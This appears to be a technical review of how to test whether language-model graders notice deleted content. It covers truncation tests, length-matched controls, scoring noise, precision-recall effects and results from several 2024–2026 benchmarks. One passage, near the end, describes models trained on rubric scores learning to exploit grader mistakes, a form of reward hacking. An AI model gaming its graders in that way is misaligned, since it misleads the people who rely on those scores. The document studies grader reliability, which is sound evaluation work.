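A checker should confirm that the target content is gone, that everything else is intact, that the text still reads naturally and that the expected relation applies. Deleting a whole sentence guarantees only that the other sentences are unchanged. All four points need checking when a language model has rewritten the response.

In MAWILE, a separate language model checks the edits and discards those that fail, but the choice of model that writes the edits still has a large effect on detection rates. Hassell and colleagues ran the same tests with edits by Qwen 3.8 Max and by Kimi K3. The detection rates for damaged responses differed by 7.5 percentage points on average, while the rates at which harmless changes altered the verdict differed by only 0.5 points. In the most extreme case, the same grader of school mathematics detected 48.6% of the damage in Qwen's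 edits and 67.6% in Kimi's. Detection rates from different sets of edits are therefore not directly comparable.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from RAND that lets a person accept, edit or reject each test case. The tool has no test devoted to deletion. The closest is a mode that edits an agent's record so that the agent breaks a rule in the rubric. One model plans the edits, another makes them, and a third can verify the outcome. Reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 records degraded in this way, but only 2 of the 16 edited to improve the agent's conduct. Dev, Sloan and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety guardrails in GPT-4o, the model that wrote the edits. FBI, an earlier benchmark of damaged answers, also relied on people to check its edits.

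The harness includes a test that complements a deletion test by rewriting a response in fewer words while keeping the facts. If a grader lowers its score as much for the compressed version as for one with a fact missing, length may explain both drops.

### Running the grader

The grader can score the two versions separately or compare them side by side. Separate scoring is closer to ordinary use, where the grader sees one response and has no intact version to compare it with. Side-by-side comparison makes the missing text easier to spot and avoids some of the problems of numerical scales, but the result may depend on which version comes first.

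MAWILE uses damaged responses only with graders that score one response at a time. Its pairwise tests compare answers from two different systems, and damaging the better answer doesn't necessarily make it the worse one. *BabelJudge* avoids this problem by comparing each response with its own damaged copy. If the damage makes the copy worse, the original is the right choice, and nobody has to label the pair.

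For each language, *BabelJudge* takes 10 reference responses from an existing dataset and damages each one in five ways. Two of these delete text, by truncation or by removing names. The others shuffle sentences, alter numbers or pad the response with repeated sentences. With two severities, this makes 100 pairs per language. Each pair goes to the grader in both orders, for 200 judgements. The only grader tested was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The main measures are:

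accuracy = (choices of the undamaged response) / (choices of either response)

order consistency = (pairs with the same verdict in both orders) / (all pairs)

position bias = (share of wins for the undamaged response when shown first) − (share when shown second)

A fourth measure, v, is the share of padded pairs in which the grader prefers the padded response. The reliability score R combines all four:

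R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1))

In English, the grader had an accuracy of 0.815, an order consistency of 0.63 and a position bias of 0.07. The first bracket comes to 0.741 and the second to 0.944, so R is 0.70. The last bracket has no effect unless the grader prefers padding more than half the time. The highest v in any language was 0.25, so the penalty for favouring long answers never applied. R was 0.714 in Hindi, 0.695 in Arabic and 0.550 in Swahili, which is below the 0.65 that *BabelJudge* recommends as a minimum for use. (The paper's text gives the gap between Hindi and Swahili as 23 points, but its table and formula both give 16.)

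These figures are weaker evidence about truncation than they might seem. If the grader declared no ties, an accuracy of 0.815 means 37 wrong choices out of 200. An order consistency of 0.63 means the verdict flipped with the order in 37 of the 100 pairs. Each flipped pair contains exactly one wrong choice, so the flips account for all the errors. The grader therefore preferred the undamaged response in both orders in the other 63 pairs. Under the stricter rule that Zheng and colleagues used, its success rate was 63% rather than 81.5%.

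Only 20 of those 100 pairs involved truncation, and the main tables don't report them separately. The published totals are consistent with the grader choosing the undamaged response in both orders for all 20 pairs, or changing its choice when the order was swapped for all 20.

### Turning scores into a result

When the grader scores each version separately, the tester can summarise the scores in several ways. Suppose it gives five pairs these scores out of 10:

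| Pair | Original response | Damaged response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

- The detection rate is the share of damaged responses that score below their originals: 3/5, or 60%.
- The share of unchanged scores is 2/5, or 40%.
- The mean drop is (0 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.8 points.
- The paired win rate counts a drop as 1, a tie as a half and a rise as 0. Here it is (3 + 2 × 0.5)/5, or 0.80. A grader that gives every response the same score gets 0.50.
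- The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares every damaged response with every original, and not only with its own. It is the share of these comparisons in which the damaged response scores lower, again counting ties as a half. Of the 25 comparisons here, the original scores higher in 13 and ties in 4, so the AUROC is 15/25, or 0.60.

The AUROC is lower than the paired win rate because the damaged copy of an excellent answer can outscore an intact but mediocre one. Fox and colleagues report both and treat the paired figure as an upper limit on what the grader could do in practice, where no intact version of the note is available. For a developer who wants to filter out incomplete answers with a fixed pass mark, the AUROC is more relevant.

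The same grader can score very differently depending on how a metric treats ties. Suppose a grader prefers the original in 10 pairs out of 100 and declares a tie in the other 90. Its detection rate is 10% and its paired win rate is 0.55. *BabelJudge*'s accuracy formula excludes ties, so it would give this grader 100%.

Some ties occur because the scale is too coarse to register a small loss, and others because scores are already at the maximum. If an answer has strengths worth 12 points on a scale that stops at 10, removing a 1-point strength still leaves its score at 10. Both problems probably affected Mittal and Arike's test, which used a 0-to-4 scale. With 10% of the middle steps removed, DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave 95.1% of the solutions the maximum score. Such a tie doesn't show whether the grader missed the gap or noticed it but had no suitable lower score to give.

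Mittal and Arike suggest a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, which would reduce ties but also make small random differences visible. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models score 996 short answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 4. The GPT model gave exactly the same score on two runs only 36% of the time on average, though its scores typically differed by just 0.24 points. If any drop counts as a detection, variations of this size will produce many false detections. The tester can require a minimum drop, but must set it before seeing the results.

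MAWILE lets the tester set different rules for harmless and harmful changes. In Hassell and colleagues' example, which uses scores from 1 to 10, a score counts as stable if it moves by no more than one point after a harmless change, while any fall after a harmful change counts as a detection. A fall from 8 to 7 would therefore count as a correct result in both tests.

Averaging over different kinds of damage can also hide a complete failure. In MAWILE's tests on chatbot conversations, graders detected between 47.4% and 68.9% of the damage. One of the better graders missed every broken formatting instruction but did well enough on other tests to offset this. The main tables don't give separate figures for the two deletion operators, so they don't show how well any of these graders noticed missing text.

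### Separating a drop from noise

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores for a given response had a standard deviation of about 0.60. The responses were good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4, so a typical deletion test would start from similar scores.

To see how such noise affects a deletion test, suppose that repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, and that the grader scores each version n times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

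standard error = σ × √(2/n)

The 2 accounts for variation in both versions' scores. With one score per version, the standard error is 0.71, so a one-point drop is 1.4 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. If the grader scores each version four times, the standard error falls to 0.35 and the same drop is 2.8 standard errors. With Yagubyan's figure of 0.60, the drop would be 1.2 standard errors with one score per version and 2.4 with four.

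Repeated scoring is most useful when the tester wants to know whether the grader noticed one particular deletion. If only the average over many responses matters, adding more responses is usually better. With 100 pairs and one score for each version, noise of 0.5 adds a standard error of only 0.07 to the mean drop. These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Fox and colleagues made several deletions from notes on the same consultation, so they resampled whole consultations rather than individual notes to estimate the uncertainty in their results.

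*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured how quickly average scores settle as runs are added, using graders that score the safety of models from 0 to 100. For the safer models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. The average of nine runs was typically only 0.9 points away, but this gap understates the error because the ten-run average includes those same nine runs.

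Testers sometimes try to remove the noise by setting the grader's temperature to zero, which makes its choice of words less random. In Yagubyan's study, where two models repeatedly compared two responses, this reduced the share of verdicts that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Repetition doesn't help if the grader overlooks the same gap every time, because averaging removes only random error.

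### Why the unedited text must be rescored

Testers often have scores for the original responses already, but comparing the damaged versions with those scores can mislead, because a grader may score the same response differently the second time. Suppose a grader gives an answer 7 or 8 with equal probability, a standard deviation of 0.5. If it scores the unedited answer twice, the second score will be lower a quarter of the time. A tester who counts any lower score as a detection would therefore report a detection rate of 25% for a deletion that the grader never noticed.

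Selecting good originals makes this worse. Suppose the tester has many such answers and keeps only those that scored 8. If the grader scores the unedited answers again, they will average 7.5. The half-point drop comes entirely from the selection, but a tester who compared the damaged versions with the old scores would attribute it to the deletion. Rescoring the unedited answers and using those scores for the comparison removes this error.

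The grader may also have changed. Mohammadi ran one grader in August and again in October with the same model and prompt, but with newer software to run the model. The grader flagged 33 of 100 faultless records in August and 23 of the same 100 in October. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an evaluation moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. The tester should therefore score the original and damaged versions in the same session with the same settings, and score the originals at least twice to measure how often scores fall without any deletion.

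For graders that return a flag instead of a score, Mohammadi takes the share of damaged records that the grader flags and subtracts the share of their intact versions that it flags. The need for this subtraction is clearest with a grader that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault, including the skipped eligibility check, left the reply unchanged, so the grader couldn't have seen them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching intact records just as often, so the difference was zero. A smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty records, but it also flagged all 100 of the faultless ones.

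The Judge Reliability Harness shows how a missing baseline could mislead in the other direction, by making it seem that shorter text confuses graders. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, four graders gave compressed rewrites the expected mark only 47.5% of the time on average, but they did so even less often for exact copies of the essays, at 37.5%. With about ten essays in each test, the gap between the two figures means little, but the results give no basis for blaming the compression.

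### Deciding whether a grader passes

A tester who deletes several amounts can also calculate the slope, the change in score for each additional fraction deleted. Based on the averages that Mittal and Arike report, GPT-4.1 lowered its 0-to-4 score by about 0.15 points for each additional 10% of the middle steps deleted, compared with 0.14 for o4-mini and 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The reference scores, which GPT-4.1 produced when given the full solution and a list of the deleted steps, fell by 0.23 points for the same amount deleted. The slope is useful because it doesn't depend on how generous a grader is overall, but it can still be too shallow if many answers get the maximum score.

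Khomiakov and Frellsen propose using their slope test to reject graders before anyone relies on them. The line they fit is

performance = β₀ + β₁ × (amount of noise) + error

where β₁ is the slope that has to be significantly below zero. For a deletion test, the fraction deleted would take the place of the noise, and the score would take the place of performance.

They tried this on GPT-5-mini with five repeats per noise level. On all four text datasets, performance fell significantly as they dropped words and added typos. When they added noise to tables of numbers, it fell in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that required predicting a number. In all these experiments, the model did tasks such as deciding whether a film review with added noise was positive, rather than grading answers. The results therefore show that the procedure can distinguish a model that responds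 to damage from one that doesn't, but not how often graders notice deletions.

It is also unclear how much a flat line should count against a grader. Khomiakov and Frellsen suspected that the model relied on shortcuts or memory in tasks where noise made no difference. Its median accuracy was lower on those tasks, at 61.8% compared with 69.1% on the others, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero (−3.6 to 18.6 points). A line may also be flat because there were too few repeats, or because performance started near its minimum. Guessing gets half the answers right with two categories and a fifth with five, so accuracy has less room to fall on a two-category task.

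Requiring only a significant slope is also a weak test. With 450 solutions at each level, DeepSeek-V3.1's decline was far larger than chance would produce, so it would pass the rule with a slope less than half as steep as the reference. A stricter test needs a standard for how far the score should fall. Some testers don't set one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), for example, reports the drops for truncated answers without a pass mark, because nothing in the data establishes how large they should be.

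## Why a score can hold steady or rise when text is removed

Many scores combine two measures that a deletion can push in opposite directions. Precision is the share of what a response says that is right, and recall is the share of what it should have said that is there:

precision = (units of the response that match the reference) / (all units of the response)

recall = (units of the reference that the response matches) / (all units of the reference)

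A unit can be a word, a sentence or a fact. Deleting text can't raise recall, just as it couldn't raise completeness in the burn answer. But it raises precision whenever the deleted part had a smaller share of units matching the reference than the whole response did.

Suppose a response and its reference each have ten units. Six units of the response match the reference, including all of the first five. A tester then cuts off the second half of the response.

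| | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First half only | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

The harmonic mean, often called the F-measure, is a standard way to combine the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If each match pairs one unit of the response with one unit of the reference, F equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. This gives 12/20 for the full response and 10/15 for the half. So F rises after a deletion if the share of deleted units that matched is less than half of F before the deletion. Here one of the five deleted units matched, and 0.20 is below 0.30. If two of the five had matched, with still six matches in the full response, F would have fallen to 8/15, or 0.53.

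If the four deleted units that didn't match were false, the half may be the better answer, even though it also lost one correct unit. But if they were true and missing from the reference, the reader has lost five useful units and the score has still gone up.

### How older metrics scored truncated text

He and colleagues found this effect in older automatic metrics. Their tests required a score to keep falling as the damage to a text grew. They started with human-written texts and left the references unchanged. For truncation, they removed words from the end, so a text could stop mid-sentence.

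On summaries of news articles, versions of BERTScore, BARTScore and ROUGE failed, as did UniEval's overall score. PRISM-QE failed on paragraphs translated from TED talks. MAUVE failed on Wikipedia paragraphs when it used the language model GPT-2. MAUVE's score dropped after the smallest cut and then hardly changed as more text was removed.

BERTScore compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, and it has precision, recall and F versions. As He and colleagues cut more from the summaries, recall fell, but precision rose enough to keep F from falling. They suspected that people who summarise the same article agree more about what to put first than about what to put last. The worked example has the same pattern, with its matches concentrated at the start.

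Every metric passed on a set of German-to-English translations from WMT, a machine translation competition. Most of these texts were single sentences, and the two human translations of each usually differed by only a few words. Nearly everything He and colleagues cut had therefore matched the reference. If nine units in ten match and the one that doesn't is in the second half, cutting that half lowers F from 0.90 to 0.67. The same metric can therefore pass on one dataset and fail on another.

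He and colleagues advised reporting precision, recall and F together, or giving recall more weight in the combined score. A common version that favours recall is

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

In the worked example, removing the second half lowers F₂ from 0.60 to 0.56. Recall shouldn't replace the other measures, though, because including everything in a text can raise its recall. When He and colleagues submitted each news article as its own summary, BERTScore's recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, while its F-measure fell from 0.223 to 0.065.

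### What carries over to language-model graders

The same method can be used to test language-model graders, but the failures it found in other metrics can't be assumed to apply to them. A language-model grader does not count overlapping words and often has no reference text, so BERTScore's failure on news summaries is little evidence of how such a grader would treat them.

The trade-off between precision and recall also appears when a grader combines scores for several criteria. Suppose it rates accuracy at 6 and completeness at 7, for an average of 6.5. The tester then deletes a paragraph that contained two errors and one necessary fact. The grader now gives 8 for accuracy and 6 for completeness, and the average rises to 7. The grader lowered the completeness score because it noticed the omission, but a tester who saw only the average would conclude that it had missed it.

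UniEval is the closest precedent among the older metrics. It uses a trained language model to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary, then averages the results for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Completeness is not one of the four, so it isn't surprising that the average handled truncation poorly.

A tester can avoid the problem by recording the score for each criterion. If the grader gives only an overall score, starting from error-free originals helps, because removing text can't raise their precision.

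### Length as a rival explanation

Conversely, as the burn answer showed, a grader that scores longer answers higher can mark down every shortened response, for a detection rate of 100%, without identifying what is missing.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for graders, reports how well a rule of always picking the longer answer would do, and it balances its preference items so that the rule is right only about half the time. A plain deletion test can't be balanced this way because the damaged response is always shorter.

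Length and quality are also hard to separate in ordinary comparisons. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was longer in 99.3% of the pairs that people compared. In a follow-up, annotators judged some pairs again with the lengths reversed, but the results still could not separate the effect of length from that of quality.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured both effects on the same graders. In 50 pairs, one answer was a wordier version of the other, with filler but no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other stopped at a sentence boundary after about 40% of the text. For the filler pairs, the table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a positive number means the grader favored the longer answers.

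| Grader | Preference for the longer answer in filler pairs | Complete answer chosen in truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 25 of 25 |

All five graders did well on the truncation pairs, but the filler pairs show that three of them also tended to choose the longer answer when the added text contained nothing new. Some of those three graders' success on truncation may therefore come from a preference for length. They may well notice missing content too, but the truncation pairs alone can't show whether they do.

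The preference also depends on the prompt. When Soumik told the graders to reason step by step, GPT-4o's figure rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. A length check is therefore only informative if it uses the same prompt as the deletion test.

### Length preference in the graders of 2026

More recent models seem to reward length less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave graders two correct answers to each question, one written more clearly than the other, and told the graders to ignore length. For 500 questions, they then padded the clearer answer with redundant phrases and sentences.

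All five of the 2026 models tested chose the better answer less often when it was padded. The drop was 10 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B, 11 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 18 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, chose the better answer 9 points more often when it was padded. Padding the worse answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose it 13 points more often, but did not make any of the 2026 models choose it more often.

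A grader that marks down padding isn't necessarily biased against length, since padding makes an answer less clear and a careful human reader might also like it less. But if a tester deletes a paragraph that contains a necessary fact and a lot of filler, such a grader may lower the score for the lost fact and raise it for the lost filler. The total could stay the same even though the grader detected both changes.

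All of these were side-by-side comparisons, and Lukassen and colleagues did not test graders that score one answer at a time.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no length preference in 21 graders, including several released that year. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the grader's verdict was below 0.011 for every grader. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.0025, though that model clearly preferred the longer answers in Soumik's filler pairs.

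The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in much besides length, whereas Soumik's filler pairs were meant to differ only in wordiness. The filler pairs are more relevant to a deletion test, which also changes part of an answer and keeps the rest. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single prompt and measure.

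A grader that resists being swayed by length can also be poor at noticing omissions. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in seven graders, on questions that at least one of the seven had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at keeping the right verdict when the flawed answer was padded to about twice its length. But when the flaw was an omission, it picked the better answer only 59.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was less accurate overall, did so 70.5% of the time.

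### The length-matched control

To find out whether content or length caused a drop, the tester needs two more versions of the response:

- **Replacement:** the tester removes the same sentences as in the deletion test and puts irrelevant text of equal length in their place. The content is lost but the length is unchanged.
- **Redundant deletion:** the tester deletes about as much text as in the deletion test, but only text that repeats something said elsewhere. The response gets shorter but loses no content.

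The burn answer suits this well because its last sentence, which says when to see a doctor, has 14 words, and the sentence before it, which repeats the cooling advice, has 15.

The tester could replace the advice about the doctor with "The town library will close early on Friday because the staff have a meeting." As with plain deletions, the correct scores are 11 out of 15 without the advice about the doctor and 15 without the repetition. A grader that scored only by length would get both wrong, since it would leave the first version's score unchanged and lower the second's.

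There are four possible patterns:

| Score after replacement | Score after redundant deletion | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Does not fall | The grader reacts to what the text contains, and length does not explain the drop |
| Does not fall | Falls | The grader reacts to length, so its drops in the deletion test are no evidence that it noticed missing content |
| Falls | Falls | The grader may react to both, or may mark down any altered text |
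| Does not fall | Does not fall | Neither explanation has support, and any drop in the deletion test may come from something else, such as an abrupt ending |

If both scores fall, comparing the drops helps separate the effect of missing content from the other effects of deleting text. Suppose the plain deletion lowers the score by 2 points and a redundant deletion of the same length lowers it by 0.5. Then about 1.5 points of the drop come from the missing content, assuming the two effects add up. An invariance control that keeps the length the same can show whether the grader marks down every edit. If neither score falls, the test may also have been too small to detect a real effect above the noise.

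A score that rises after redundant text is deleted is also evidence against a preference for length. Lukassen and colleagues' results suggest it may be common with current graders.

### Problems with the control

Irrelevant text is itself a fault, so a grader that lowers the score of the burn answer with the library sentence may be penalizing only that sentence, not the missing mention of a doctor. A test in *LongEval* (2025) has the same ambiguity. It replaced sections of generated papers with sections from other texts. As the share of replaced sections rose from 10% to 90%, a language-model grader's score for following instructions fell from 88% to 52%. The grader clearly responded to the swaps, but it could have been penalizing the new sections or the absence of the old ones.

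He and colleagues also replaced sentences with irrelevant ones, and their list of failures includes no metric for this test, not even those that failed on truncation. Replacement is easier to detect because it lowers the score. In the worked example, replacing the last five units with irrelevant ones lowers precision, recall and F to 0.50, whereas deleting the same five raised F to 0.67. A scorer that passes the replacement test can therefore still fail on deletion.

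The tester can remove the ambiguity by putting the same irrelevant sentence in two copies of the burn answer. In one copy, the library sentence replaces the advice about the doctor, and in the other it replaces the repeated cooling advice. The two copies are almost the same length. If the grader gives a lower score to the copy without the advice about the doctor, the library sentence can't be the reason, because both copies contain it.

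A different problem with redundant deletion is that text can look redundant when it isn't. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, built a system that hides a sentence from the reader if a separate model judges that the text already shown implies it. They then read 936 of the hidden passages in context and found that hiding them had harmed the answer in 59% of cases. In a list of names, for example, the system hid "It is a unisex name." because the same sentence had appeared earlier about a different name. It also hid direct answers, such as the chemical symbol for sodium, as repeats of the question.

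Alyosify and colleagues used another language model to check whether a reader could recover what was hidden, but the check wrongly passed about nine in ten of the harmful cases. Raising the certainty threshold for hiding a sentence left the harmful share at around 60%. A set of tighter rules reduced it to about 10% on new prompts. One of these rules allowed a sentence in a list item to count as redundant only if the same item already implied it.

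If a tester's deletions of redundant text were as unreliable as the original system's, a good grader would rightly lower the score for many of the shortened answers and would appear to prefer longer ones. People therefore need to read these deletions before the tester relies on them.

There may also be too little redundant text to delete. In one set of answers, Alyosify and colleagues' duplicate detector marked only 1.9% to 4.8% of sentences as restatements. A tester who can't find enough can add some, as *BabelJudge* does in its padding test, and compare the padded response with the original. Because the tester wrote the repetition, they can be much more confident that removing it loses no content.

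## How often graders lower the score after controlled deletions

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested five graders on FBI, a benchmark of 2,400 altered answers. All five graders are now obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest. The test is still worth studying closely because the researchers reported missing content separately from wrong content and tried 11 ways of prompting a grader.

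### The FBI benchmark

GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, answered 500 prompts and then altered its own answers. The alterations fall into 22 categories across long-form writing, facts, instruction following and reasoning. Seventeen graduate students compared the altered answers with the originals and counted an alteration as damage only if they thought it should lower the score. This produced 1,884 damaged answers. Another 516 answers are controls whose scores should not change. Some are alterations that the students judged harmless, and the rest are paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

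Two of the categories consist of missing content. In "remove fact" (69 answers), the answer is missing a critical fact. In "do less" (100 answers), it gives less than the user explicitly asked for, such as three tips instead of five. Edits in the "comprehensiveness" category introduce vagueness and irrelevant material as well as omissions, so the results are weak evidence of how graders respond to deletion.

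The table shows the share of altered answers that GPT-4-Turbo did not mark down when it scored one answer at a time. Lower is better for the first three kinds of alteration, and higher is better for harmless rewrites.

| What the grader had to do | Removed fact | "Do less" | Calculation error | Harmless rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score only | 94% | 68% | 19% | 83% |
| Explain, then score | 64% | 43% | 23% | 71% |
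| Explain and score with a rubric | 99% | 92% | 32% | 96% |
| The same, on one named quality | 99% | 83% | 35% | 97% |

When GPT-4-Turbo gave only a score, it missed 65 of the 69 removed facts but only 28 of the 149 calculation errors. It also missed 95% of the answers that made a false assumption about the instructions and 92% of those that carried out the steps in the wrong order.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo for an explanation made it readier to lower any score, but it is unclear whether this also helped it notice missing facts. When asked only for a score, it marked down 6% of the answers with a missing fact and at most 17% of the harmless rewrites, so its few drops are no evidence that it noticed the gaps. When also asked for an explanation, it marked down 36% of the answers with a missing fact and at most 29% of the harmless rewrites. With 69 answers, chance could easily produce a difference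 of that size.

The "do less" answers are a different matter. The grader marked down 57% of them when it had to explain itself, about twice the rate for harmless rewrites. A user's explicit request for five tips gives the grader something to count, whereas nothing in the prompt names the critical fact. (The comparison is rough, because the harmless rewrites come from all four kinds of task and don't match the damaged answers one to one.)

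### Why a rubric seemed to make things worse

The jump to 99% looks like strong evidence against rubrics, but two features of the set-up explain at least part of it.

The rubric prompts used a 1-to-3 scale, which may be too coarse to reflect the loss of one fact. Doddapaneni and colleagues also tried a 1-to-5 scale, which improved detection only slightly, so the coarse scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

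The other feature is the quality the grader had to judge. For factual questions, this was hallucination, meaning the presence of fabricated content. Deleting a fact makes the answer worse but adds no fabricated content, so a grader that followed the instruction perfectly would never change the score, and FBI would count each unchanged score as a failure.

The side-by-side comparisons show this effect without relying on the scoring scale. GPT-4-Turbo compared the original and damaged answers in both orders and could declare a tie. The table counts the cases in which it chose the original both times.

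| Instruction | Removed fact | Wrong name or place |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer and explain | 24 of 69 | 44 of 87 |
| Pick the better answer on the named quality | 5 of 69 | 60 of 87 |

When the prompt named the quality to judge, the grader got better at catching wrong names and much worse at catching missing facts. It called a tie in 58 of the 69 cases with a missing fact, which is correct if the question is which answer contains more fabrication. Under all five pairwise prompts, its failures were ties or verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, and it never preferred the incomplete answer in both orders.

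The grader may also have noticed some gaps it didn't penalise. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check the explanations behind the missed cases for any mention of an error. In the plain explain-then-score set-up, it found no such mention for the 44 missed facts. When the grader scored a named quality without a rubric, it found an error mentioned in 20 of 68 explanations. Because the check covered any error, some of those 20 may concern something other than the missing fact.

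The other graders did no better on missing facts when they explained and scored single answers. Claude 3 Opus missed 88% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 81%. Llama-3-70B marked down 18 of the 69 answers with a missing fact but only 5 of the 94 in which a plausible wrong fact replaced the right one, the reverse of the usual pattern. But it also lowered the scores of up to a quarter of the harmless rewrites, so the 18 lower scores are weak evidence that it detected the missing facts.

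### Giving the grader the original as a reference

In the last FBI set-up, the grader scored the altered answer with the original as a reference. Doddapaneni and colleagues counted a failure only when the grader gave the altered answer full marks. Prometheus 2, in the table below, is an open model trained specifically for grading.

| Grader | Full marks despite a removed fact | Full marks despite "do less" | Full marks despite a calculation error | Full marks for a harmless rewrite |
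|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 52% | 32% | 4% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 26% | 3% | 33% |
| Llama-3-70B | 6% | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| Prometheus 2 | 72% | 54% | 9% | 38% |

Llama-3-70B withheld full marks from nearly all the flawed answers, but it also did so for 87% of the harmless rewrites, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it noticed the flaws. Doddapaneni and colleagues read some of its verdicts and concluded that it rarely gives any answer a perfect score when it has a reference answer for comparison.

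Every grader in the table marked down harmless rewrites as well as answers with missing facts. GPT-4-Turbo withheld full marks from 48% of the answers with a removed fact and 37% of the harmless rewrites. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for 81% and 67%. Prometheus 2 was harsher on harmless rewrites than on answers that lacked a critical fact. The gap between flawed answers and harmless rewrites is far wider for calculation errors, where GPT-4-Turbo withheld full marks from 96% of the flawed answers.

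One likely reason is that the tester made the damaged copy from the reference itself. An answer with one fact missing still matches the rest of the reference word for word, while a harmless paraphrase differs from it throughout. A grader that deducts marks for different wording will therefore score the paraphrase lower. In ordinary use, the reference and the answer have different authors, so the grader has to compare their content despite different wording. FBI doesn't test that, so its reference results can't show how much an ordinary reference answer would help with omissions.

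### Random deletion in rubric benchmarks

Many newer benchmarks give the grader a rubric written for each question. HealthBench, for instance, pairs medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness* (2026), damaged answers to HealthBench and to WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random and added irrelevant ones, each in increasing amounts. Reversing meanings lowered scores steeply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect. Lowering the score by even a quarter often required changes to more than 35% of the sentences.

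Neither the abstract nor the plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* gives a figure for deletion, and the slopes for reversed sentences can't substitute for one. If an answer gives the same advice twice, deleting one of the two sentences leaves the answer complete, but reversing one creates a contradiction that a grader can see.

A deletion slope would also need a standard for comparison, because a correct slope depends on how the answers spread their content. Suppose the tester deletes each sentence with probability p. If any one of k sentences is enough to satisfy a criterion, the chance that the criterion is still satisfied is

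1 − pᵏ

If the criterion needs all of m sentences, the chance is

(1 − p)ᵐ

When 30% of sentences are deleted, a criterion that depends on a single sentence is still met 70% of the time. A criterion that either of two sentences could satisfy is still met 91% of the time, and one that needs both is still met 49% of the time. Three answers with the same starting score could therefore lose an average of 30%, 9% and 51% of their points, even with a perfect grader. A tester who saw only the 9% loss might wrongly conclude that the grader had missed the deletions.

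Criteria with negative points also make the slope harder to interpret. They apply when an answer does something harmful, so deleting the harmful sentence should raise the score. In MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about mental health, 39% of the criteria are such penalties.

### Two reasons for an unchanged rubric score

If a tester deletes the last sentence of the burn answer, which says when to see a doctor, and the score stays at 100%, the rubric may have no criterion about seeing a doctor. In that case, the grader applied the rubric correctly, and the rubric has a gap. Or the rubric may include that criterion, and the grader may have marked it as met even though nothing left in the answer supports it.

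Using a better grader won't fix a missing criterion, nor will a longer rubric help if the grader ignores the text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for models trained on rubric scores. A model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes or to satisfy an incomplete rubric that the grader applies correctly. To reduce their dependence on any single grader, the researchers checked the trained model with a panel of three other graders.

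The total score can't separate the two causes. If there is no noise and each deletion affects at most one criterion, then

share of deletions that lower the score = (share that a criterion covers) × (share of those that the grader acts on)

A result of 48% could mean that the rubric covers 60% of the deletions and the grader lowers the score for 80% of those, or that the rubric covers 48% and the grader lowers the score for all of them.

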